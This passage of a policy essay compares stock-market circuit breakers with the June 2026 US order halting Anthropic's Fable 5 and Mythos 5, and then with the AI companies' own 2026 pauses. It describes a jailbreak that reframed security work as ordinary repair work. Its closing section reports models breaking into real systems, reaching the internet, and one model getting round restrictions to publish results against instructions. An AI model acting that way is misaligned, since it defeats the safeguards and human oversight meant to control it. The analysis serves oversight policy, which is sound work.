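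The number of people or companies that must comply also matters. Survey researchers can average over thousands of households, and a warning still makes a town safer if a tenth of its residents don't take shelter. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and a single refusal could leave the most dangerous model running. The other companies would then have to decide whether to stay halted while a rival gained ground. So far the only direct evidence of how a developer responds to a government halt comes from the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, and one case is not enough to estimate how quickly compliance falls with repeated false alarms.

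## Stock-market trading halts in China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

A circuit breaker is a rule that makes a stock exchange stop trading when prices move by a set amount. Like a halt on frontier AI, it interrupts a valuable activity at the expense of the firms involved. But it needs no human judgement. A computer compares a share index with a public threshold throughout the day, and trading usually resumes at a fixed time.

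Triggering a halt automatically cuts the decision time to almost nothing but makes the decision somewhat less accurate. A computer can measure a 5% fall precisely, but it can't determine whether investors are panicking or have good reasons to think companies are worth less. A pause might calm a panic, but if the new prices are sensible, it only delays them and the halt is a false alarm. Economists often disagree about which of these happened, even years later.

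Traders can't disobey a circuit breaker, because the exchange stops matching their orders. False alarms can still do damage if traders start rushing to trade before the next halt, or if regulators abandon the rule. In January 2016 China's regulator abandoned its circuit breaker four trading days after it took effect, and blamed the rush to trade before a halt.

### Four days in January

After China's stock market crashed in the summer of 2015, regulators drafted a circuit breaker in September and announced in December that it would start on the first trading day of 2016, according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). The breaker tracked the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% move in either direction before 2:45 p.m. would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day, according to China Daily (2016).

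On Monday 4 January the index was down about 4% for most of the morning. Its loss reached 5% at 1:13 p.m., which triggered a 15-minute halt. After trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in less than six minutes, according to Xu (2016) in *A股熔断 三大信号牵动后市*. The market closed at 1:33 p.m., almost an hour and a half early.

An analyst at the bank UBS, quoted by cnyes (2016), calculated that 11% of the day's turnover in the index's shares came in those last six minutes. He thought investors had hurried to sell because they feared they soon wouldn't be able to. Six minutes was about 4% of the day's trading time, so the pace was unusual. But orders would have built up during the 15-minute stop. If the stop is counted, that 11% of turnover came from about 14% of the session, so a backlog could explain the volume as well as a rush could.

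The next day the China Securities Regulatory Commission defended the rule in a statement printed in Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016). The commission said that the halt had given investors some time to cool off, that China had no experience with such a rule, and that the market would need time to adapt.

On Thursday 7 January the index opened 1.66% down and never got back to that level. According to Tang (2016), it hit the first threshold at about 9:42 a.m. and the second within two minutes of reopening. The market closed at 9:58, according to the Hong Kong exchange's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (HKEX, 2016). Investors had been able to trade for about 14 minutes. The computers took time to calculate the index and stop orders, so some trades went through after each threshold was reached, and the index had fallen 5.38% and 7.21% when the two halts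 took effect.

That night the regulator suspended the circuit breaker. It said the rule was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to a statement quoted in SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*. It blamed a "magnet effect" that led investors to sell as the index approached a threshold.

The Shanghai Composite, a broader index, rose 1.97% the next day, which SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* (2016) links to the suspension. But investors had other reasons for relief. They had feared a wave of selling because a ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire, and on 7 January the regulator replaced the ban with a limit of 1% of a company's shares in any three months. The fall that morning had also followed a sharp devaluation of the yuan, so the circuit breaker was only one of several things frightening investors that week.

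### The magnet effect

A fund that has to raise cash by the end of the day to repay its clients can wait for a better price if the market is down 1%. If the market is down 4.5% and trading stops at 5%, waiting is risky, so the fund sells at a price it would otherwise have refused. The sale pushes the index closer to 5% and gives the next fund a stronger reason to sell. The expectation of a halt can therefore help to cause one. This effect should be stronger near a threshold that closes the market for the day, because anyone who hasn't sold by then must wait until the next day.

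*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market with and without a circuit breaker. With one, prices swing much more as they near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely, and trading surges. The data in the paper supported these predictions. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Chen works, a circuit breaker also generally lowers share prices in the model.

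The effect is hard to measure in real markets because the bad news that drives an index towards its threshold can also make trading faster and more volatile. Isolating the effect requires estimating what the same market would have done without a threshold. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) partly addresses this problem by studying stocks that rose to their daily price ceilings during a market collapse. Stocks already tend to be drawn towards such ceilings, and on one measure this pull became six times as strong when the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. Bad news about the market is unlikely to explain an upward pull. But the study covers only a small group of stocks, and the other measures may show a weaker effect.

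Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, studied the halts of 4 and 7 January 2016. They found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made trading take longer to settle on a price. They also note that individual investors dominate the Chinese market, so professional traders elsewhere might respond differently.

### How the United States arrived at its thresholds

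American exchanges had a similar experience in 1997 but kept their rule. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and their industry advisers, traces the first rule to the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day.

| Rule adopted | Thresholds |
|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points (12% and 19%) |
| January 1997 | 350 and 550 points (5.4% and 8.5%) |
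| April 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% |

On 27 October 1997 the Dow had fallen 350 points by 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, the index lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the exchanges closed for the day. Because shares had risen since January, 350 points was now a fall of only 4.54%. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, noted that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. They found little sign of the shortage of buyers and sellers that the halt was meant to guard against, so by that standard it was a false alarm. The consensus afterwards was that the thresholds were too low, and that their nearness and the prospect of the market closing early might have added to the selling.

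The points-based thresholds had become more sensitive without anyone deciding to make them so. An AI halt triggered by a fixed test score or amount of computing power could also become more sensitive as ordinary models improved.

The exchanges moved the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%, which proved too high. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes without setting off a halt. The 2012 rule, a compromise, uses the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Falls of 7% and 13% before 3:25 p.m. each stop trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

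### Four halts in ten days

As Covid-19 spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 crossed the 7% threshold four times.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. However, its members were assessing their own rule, and during the same ten days the US central bank cut interest rates to nearly zero and announced emergency lending. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* makes a more careful comparison. It found that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged investors to buy the stocks that had fallen hardest.

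The Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March before recovering some of the loss, and it fell 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the 13% threshold. A very strong magnet effect should have pushed the index to the threshold on at least one of those days. A weaker effect could still have made the four halts come sooner.

Evidence from just before the halts is mixed. The WFE, the global trade body for exchanges and so an interested party, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought prices fell faster as they neared the threshold. Both could be right, because prices can fall quickly if the traders holding back are buyers. Nobody knows what would happen near the 20% threshold, where the magnet effect ought to be strongest, because the index has not come close to it under the current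 rule.

After the first halt, some members of an industry task force doubted that it made sense to stop trading so soon after the opening. They changed their minds as more halts followed and traders got used to the procedure. Familiarity seems to have increased support for the rule, the opposite of compliance decay, but all four halts came during a real crisis, and false alarms might not have the same effect. The SEC made the rule permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022).

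### A morning with 1,278 halts

The United States also halts trading in individual securities when their prices move too far too quickly. On 24 August 2015, amid fears about the Chinese economy, this system halted trading 1,278 times, though the market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the most heavily traded fund was down more than 5% before the market opened.

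InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* explains how one set of safeguards triggered another. Many of the halts hit exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and normally trade close to their value. At the New York Stock Exchange, protections against a disorderly opening had delayed trading in nearly half of the securities the funds held. Traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth, so the funds' prices plunged, which triggered the halts. This can't be the whole explanation, because the price of a large fund of companies listed on Nasdaq, a different exchange, also swung wildly.

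Exchanges then worked to make their halt procedures consistent, as Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reports. They also changed how they set the permitted price range for a stock that has no opening trade, and the company that calculates the S&P 500 began using prices from all exchanges. Before the four market-wide halts of March 2020, single-stock halts had affected only four S&P 500 companies in total. The reforms may have helped keep that number low, but the market-wide halts also began too quickly for many single-stock halts to occur first.

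Thin trading can cause the same problem without a crisis. South Korea opened an evening session for about 2,700 stocks in September 2026. The session had 1,637 single-stock halts in its first four hours, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *KRX after-hours market triggers volatility brakes 1,600 times on debut*, while the regular session that day had about 400. Prices were less volatile overall in the evening, but there were so few traders that even a small order could move a stock far enough to halt it. A threshold that works well in one setting can produce mostly false alarms in another, which is a reason to recalibrate an AI test before using it on a new kind of model.

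### Why one rule lasted

China's threshold was low for such a volatile market. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, calculated that the rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the summer of 2015. By contrast, the S&P 500 fell 7% during a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021, and four of those falls triggered the halts of March 2020.

The Chinese thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, and the second closed the market, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had very little time. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) called the triggers too low and too close together. If the United States had closed its market two points beyond its first threshold, at 9%, trading would have ended early on three of the four halt days in March 2020, including 18 March, when the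 index later recovered nearly half of its loss. This assumes that traders would have behaved the same under the stricter rule, and a magnet effect would have made matters worse.

Experience helped the American rule too. Its designers had learned from the events of 1997 and 2010, and by 2020 the exchanges were testing the system four times a year. China put its thresholds into full effect on the first day, without similar experience to draw on.

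South Korea's recent experience suggests that the number of halts matters less than how disruptive each one is. Its "sidecar" stops computer-driven program trading for five minutes when index futures move at least 5% and stay there for a minute, while ordinary orders continue. Sidecars had been triggered 72 times in 2026 by 30 July, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market* reports that at least one was triggered in each of ten consecutive sessions that month. Critics say that orders pile up during the pause and that traders may rush to beat it. The United States abandoned the same device in 1999, but Korea was still using it in November, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Five minutes without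 program trading is probably not disruptive enough to force a repeal, even if the halt does little good.

Korea's full circuit breaker is more disruptive, and it had fired eight times in 2026 by 29 July, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). It fired again in October. UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) gives its thresholds as 8%, 15% and 20%, and only the last closes the market for the day. A rule with wide gaps between thresholds has stayed in force through many more halts than the Chinese one did. This makes the gap a more convincing explanation than frequency alone, although comparing three countries with different investors and politics can't settle the question.

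### Hurrying before an AI halt

A developer that expected a halt might hurry to finish its work first. This is an inference from how traders behave, not a finding about AI companies. A government might, for example, halt any developer whose model reaches a published score on a test of dangerous capabilities. A company just below that score, with two weeks left in a training run, might then rent more computers, skip safety checks or bring forward a release. Rushing like this could increase the danger the halt is supposed to reduce, whereas in a stock market it mostly makes prices worse.

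The temptation would probably grow with the expected length of the halt. A trader shut out for 15 minutes loses little, but a developer facing a halt with no end date is more like a Chinese investor watching the index approach a 7% fall. Unlike a trader, who usually can't influence the trigger, a developer can also postpone the test that could set it off.

The comparison with AI has limits. A company can't speed up a training run as easily as a fund can sell shares, and a regulator can watch a few developers more closely than an exchange can watch millions of investors. A developer would also have less to gain from rushing if it expected its rivals to stop too.

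Keeping the threshold secret would make it harder for companies to rush to finish models before a halt, but they couldn't plan for it and might think the order arbitrary. Tyler's research on legitimacy suggests that they would then be less willing to obey. A short first halt, well separated from any long one, would give them less reason to hurry, but legislators will have to decide how far apart to put the steps. The order could also cover any model finished in the preceding few weeks, so that a company gained nothing by finishing early.

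## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order, and within hours users around the world had lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order followed no published threshold and had no end date. Stock exchanges, by contrast, announce in advance what fall in prices will stop trading and for how long. The order is the closest real example of a hair-trigger halt on frontier AI, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the evidence justified it.

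Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic considered Mythos better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable's safeguards were meant to keep the public from using those abilities.

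### A day to stop, eighteen to restart

| Date (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models |
| 11 June, night | Amazon tells officials it has got around Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
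| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable returns to the public |

Most of the times for events on 11 and 12 June come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources on both sides. The activation time, counted from Amazon's call, was about a day. Anthropic carried out the order in less than five hours of that, so the decision took longer than the execution.

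The order stopped access to the models but let Anthropic keep training their successors. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as a licence requirement for any export or transfer of the two models, including to foreigners who worked at Anthropic. If the government had feared that AI was speeding up its own development, it would have needed an order restricting training.

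Under the order as written, American customers could also have kept using both models. Anthropic cut them off because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Such checks are difficult. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a foreign employee's request may reach a model through a company's internal tools or an automated agent. Better preparation might have allowed a narrower halt, but that might not have satisfied the officials. According to Axios' source at Anthropic, the officials had already demanded at 1 p.m. that both models come down.

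Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the first step restored Mythos to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. The list had about 100 organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The second step, 18 days after the order, restored access for everyone else.

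The shorter a halt is expected to be, the less evidence officials should need to start it. Suppose a real leak of dangerous abilities would do as much net harm as 100 days without the models. Under the one-shot rule, an 18-day halt is worthwhile if the chance of a leak is above about 15%. If officials could finish their review in three days, a 3% chance would be enough. A government that wants to act on weak early evidence therefore has good reason to invest in fast reviews. Some harms don't shrink with the length of the halt, however, such as customers learning that the model can disappear overnight.

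### Two accounts of the same bypass

A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Press reports named Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, as the company that found a jailbreak for Fable. Amazon declined to discuss the matter, but Anthropic confirmed Amazon's role on 30 June.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account on X the day after the order. He said officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Sacks said the government had then reluctantly imposed the controls. Rozenshtein notes that Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

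Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the order, says the government had provided only verbal evidence, but the company had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In its view, the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass.

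The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. Officials told Axios they had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the 1 p.m. call mentioned a national security threat but gave no details, and a source familiar with the company told Nolan that nobody had raised such a threat before. Both accounts could be true if the earlier conversations were about a jailbreak that nobody called a national security threat until the afternoon.

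In a later, more detailed account, Anthropic acknowledges that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, which the first statement left out. But the company says that every other model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and that several could find all the same flaws. This is important evidence if the results are right, but Anthropic ran the tests itself while it badly wanted its models back.

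Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, gave the most detailed outside assessment. According to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic had asked her to read the Amazon report, though she said the company wasn't paying her. She also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used some code with publicly known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to look for security problems but cooperated when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then took several more steps by hand to produce scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this routine defensive work and thought the order was misguided.

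Moussouris's account supports Anthropic's, but she was only one reader of the report, Anthropic chose her, and she didn't describe any tests of her own. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter that called the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter adds little evidence on the technical question, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

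Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This verdict would be striking if it came directly from CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order, but it became public through Anthropic. Safeguards can also be strong overall and still have one serious weakness.

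Some evidence on the government's side is even harder to assess. At least five other companies called officials about Fable on Thursday evening and Friday morning. If they were passing on Amazon's finding, their calls added little confirmation, much like the Nevada seismometers that shared a communications fault. Semafor, a news site, reported that the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but said the basis for this suspicion was unclear. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised it. If the suspicion was correct, the case for haste was much stronger than it was on the Amazon report alone.

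### What makes a jailbreak serious

After the order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

The Amazon technique scores low on the first question if other models can do the same things. It would probably score high on the last, because Moussouris found it easy (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic emphasised how little the technique achieved, but an official could reasonably worry more about how easy it was. If researchers needed only a simple change of wording to get past one safeguard, somebody else might find a more dangerous way through.

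The government was also worried about the model behind the safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. Haiku could reproduce Amazon's results, but that doesn't answer this concern, since another jailbreak of Haiku couldn't expose Mythos-level abilities. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* adds that Anthropic had spent months warning about the dangers of such models. Officials who believed those warnings would have put a high value on *M*, the loss a halt could avert.

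But before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The Amazon report should have made officials somewhat more worried that one existed, but it was weak evidence compared with that testing.

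### How export law became a fast halt

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein notes that this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

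The department issued the letter quickly partly because it skipped a check. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Their specialists could have given the second opinion that a hair-trigger design omits, though perhaps not by Friday evening.

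Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. If CAISI evaluated the Amazon technique before the letter went out, it probably had less than a day to do it.

The legal basis was also uncertain. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter applied to foreigners from every country, but the rule it cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. The letter also didn't explain what military intelligence use the models made possible.

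A bigger legal question is whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The user gets answers but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The export bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

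Commerce could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* compares this with reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. That is possible but laborious, and the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the running version as an export. Commerce could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some of the model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology, but the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

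No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had lost access, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The law firm represented Legion, so its criticism of the order is not neutral. The next company to receive such a letter could still argue that it is unlawful, and a court might suspend the order while it decides, so the government can't count on its next halt being as quick.

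### Was it a false alarm?

Whether the halt was a false alarm depends on what danger the officials feared. If they feared that Amazon's technique gave attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, the public evidence suggests they were wrong. The strongest of that evidence comes from Anthropic or someone it consulted, but no published evidence contradicts it.

On this reading, the threshold was too low, or the government was using the wrong trigger. Anthropic says that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks. If so, testers will find one whether a model is dangerous or safe, so the discovery has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The logic is sound, although the company had an interest in making the argument. A better trigger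 would be one that safe models rarely show, such as a universal jailbreak or a bypass that exposes an ability no other public model has.

A halt can be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. On Friday afternoon officials had a report from a credible company, the developer's own statement that the model's abilities were dangerous, and perhaps intelligence about China. Under the one-shot rule, even a modest chance of serious harm could have justified a short halt. An 18-day halt is much harder to justify, since engineers had time during it to examine the technique at length.

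Officials may instead have feared that Fable's safeguards were less reliable than Anthropic claimed. In that case the alarm was at least partly true, since the safeguards had failed to block something they should have, and Anthropic did improve them. The mistake would then be that the response was too broad, because people lost Fable for translation and spreadsheets over a problem with code. Fable already passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic could perhaps have sent all coding requests there for a few days. That would have annoyed programmers but hardly affected most other users.

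On this reading, each response needs its own threshold. A credible report might be enough to restrict coding for a weekend, while withdrawing the model worldwide would take evidence of a broad failure. The government says it did try a milder step by asking Anthropic to fix the flaw. But nobody can design and test a new safeguard in 90 minutes, so by Friday afternoon the practical choices were a crude restriction or withdrawal. If Anthropic refused both, as Sacks's account implies, it shares the blame for the breadth of the halt.

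The warning could also be called ambiguous, because the government has not published its evaluation or confirmed the suspicion about China. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Since the halt ended with an agreement rather than a finding, Lutnick could say that it had made the model safer while Anthropic could still call it a misunderstanding.

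Because the model still existed, engineers could test what the Amazon technique did. They couldn't test what else officials knew or feared, so it remained unclear whether the order was justified. A regulator can't learn much about its threshold for a halt from a case it can't classify as a hit or a false alarm. It would help if officials wrote down, on the day of the order, what finding would prove them wrong, and had someone independent check for it later.

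Members of Congress made a similar request in a bipartisan letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked Commerce what evidence it required, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the controls. Based on the evidence now public, the halt looks like a false alarm about Amazon's technique, but only the government has the evidence needed to judge whether it was also a false alarm about Fable.

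### What the halt cost

Anthropic said it had recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed available, which reduced the harm. NDTV Profit (2026) calls the shutdown commercially costly and reports that critics argue it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. Eighteen days is a meaningful delay in this industry, but nobody has shown that a Chinese company gained from it.

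The halt also hurt security in some ways. Project Glasswing's partners lost access to Mythos, which they had been using to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic's foreign staff lost access until 26 June, and Rozenshtein had warned that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order may therefore have slowed work on checking and fixing the problem it was meant to address.

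The repair also left programmers with more false alarms. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and this looks at least partly right. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. The halt led it to lower the threshold for blocking even further.

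Allied countries had no say in the decision. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards, yet the order made no exception for Britain. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable when it was shut off. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Politicians in both countries took the episode as a reason to depend less on American technology. If they succeed, a future American halt will apply to fewer of the world's most capable models.

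For more immediate protection, British lawyers writing on Mondaq advise businesses to plan for sudden shutdowns, be ready to switch providers and consider using older models. They note that Anthropic's standard terms exclude liability when the law forces it to suspend a service, so customers bear their own losses. They also report that a British MP has proposed giving ministers a shutdown power of their own, so the order has led some people to want a British kill switch as well as leading others to want independence from America's.

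### Whether companies will obey the next one

Anthropic obeyed within hours, even though it thought the order was wrong. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. By the government's account, the company had refused an informal request to withdraw the same model earlier that day. Unlike the request, the order was legally binding, and breaking export law can bring criminal penalties. A halt system that relies on companies stopping voluntarily might not have worked here.

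Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, without a public order like the one Anthropic had received. But it said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA.

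If the June order was a false alarm, compliance decay should have made the next company less willing to cooperate, but OpenAI was apparently more willing. Fear may explain this better than trust. A person familiar with the order told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House". Kessler similarly told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the voluntary process. Fear can keep companies obedient for some time after they stop believing the warnings. However, two companies in one month are too few to show a trend.

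The damage may appear first in what companies tell the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI developers from being open with officials. So far Anthropic has promised to be more open, by giving the government earlier access to powerful new models, reporting significant jailbreaks and monitoring incoming reports around the clock. If it keeps these promises, officials will hear about the next danger sooner and have more time to check it. But other developers, having seen a partner's test report lead to a model being taken offline in a day, may become more careful about whom they allow to test their models.

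Suspicions of unfairness could make this worse, because people obey unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the authority treats everyone alike. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Fortune (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable cyber abilities.

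The procedure had changed little by mid-July. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system that let developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release. It expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, though Spencer Fane argues that the threat of another letter makes the system compulsory in practice. Kessler expected more rules on the release of frontier models but told Congress that more regulation would not necessarily improve national security. Later bills would try to define when the government may order a halt.

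In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, the letter does not define what would count as either, and it does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic therefore can't tell which jailbreak would lead to its models going offline again, so it has a strong incentive to block many more harmless requests than it otherwise would.

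## The pauses OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves in 2026

Anthropic took two models offline in June because the government ordered it to. Later that summer, Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some of their own work voluntarily. A company that halts itself can read its own logs and stop only the work it is worried about. It also decides what counts as a danger and how much to tell the public, so nearly everything known about these pauses comes from the two companies.

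### What stopped, and for how long

The table includes two kinds of training. Pretraining is the expensive early stage in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of data. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and rewards the model for the results it gets.

| Pause | Trigger | Time from event to pause | What stopped | Length and ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model | Model got round restrictions during internal use | No dates given | Internal use of that model | Ended several weeks before 20 July, after new tests and monitoring |
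| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack of 11–13 July; early evidence about the Astra model | At least a week | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, while OpenAI tightened security and monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest run | Same as above | At least a week | One large RL run | Until 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Apparently the same day | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October, after repairs |
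| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Not applicable | Public release planned for October | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic, cyber evaluations | Models had broken into real systems since April | About three months | All cybersecurity evaluations, from 23 July | At most 39 days for external ones, less for internal ones |
| Anthropic, risky training | The same break-ins, and an incident in a British government test | No start date given | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |
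| Anthropic, next model | None | Not applicable | Pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Most of the summer dates come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI gave no start date for its two-week pause, which must have fallen between 20 July and 18 August. OpenAI had already stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it restored them one at a time.

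The earliest pause involved an OpenAI model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Older models gave up when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff once told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but it also published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but others had already seen the method and used it in their own work, a trivial harm that the pause came too late to undo.

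### Three chances to stop the agents

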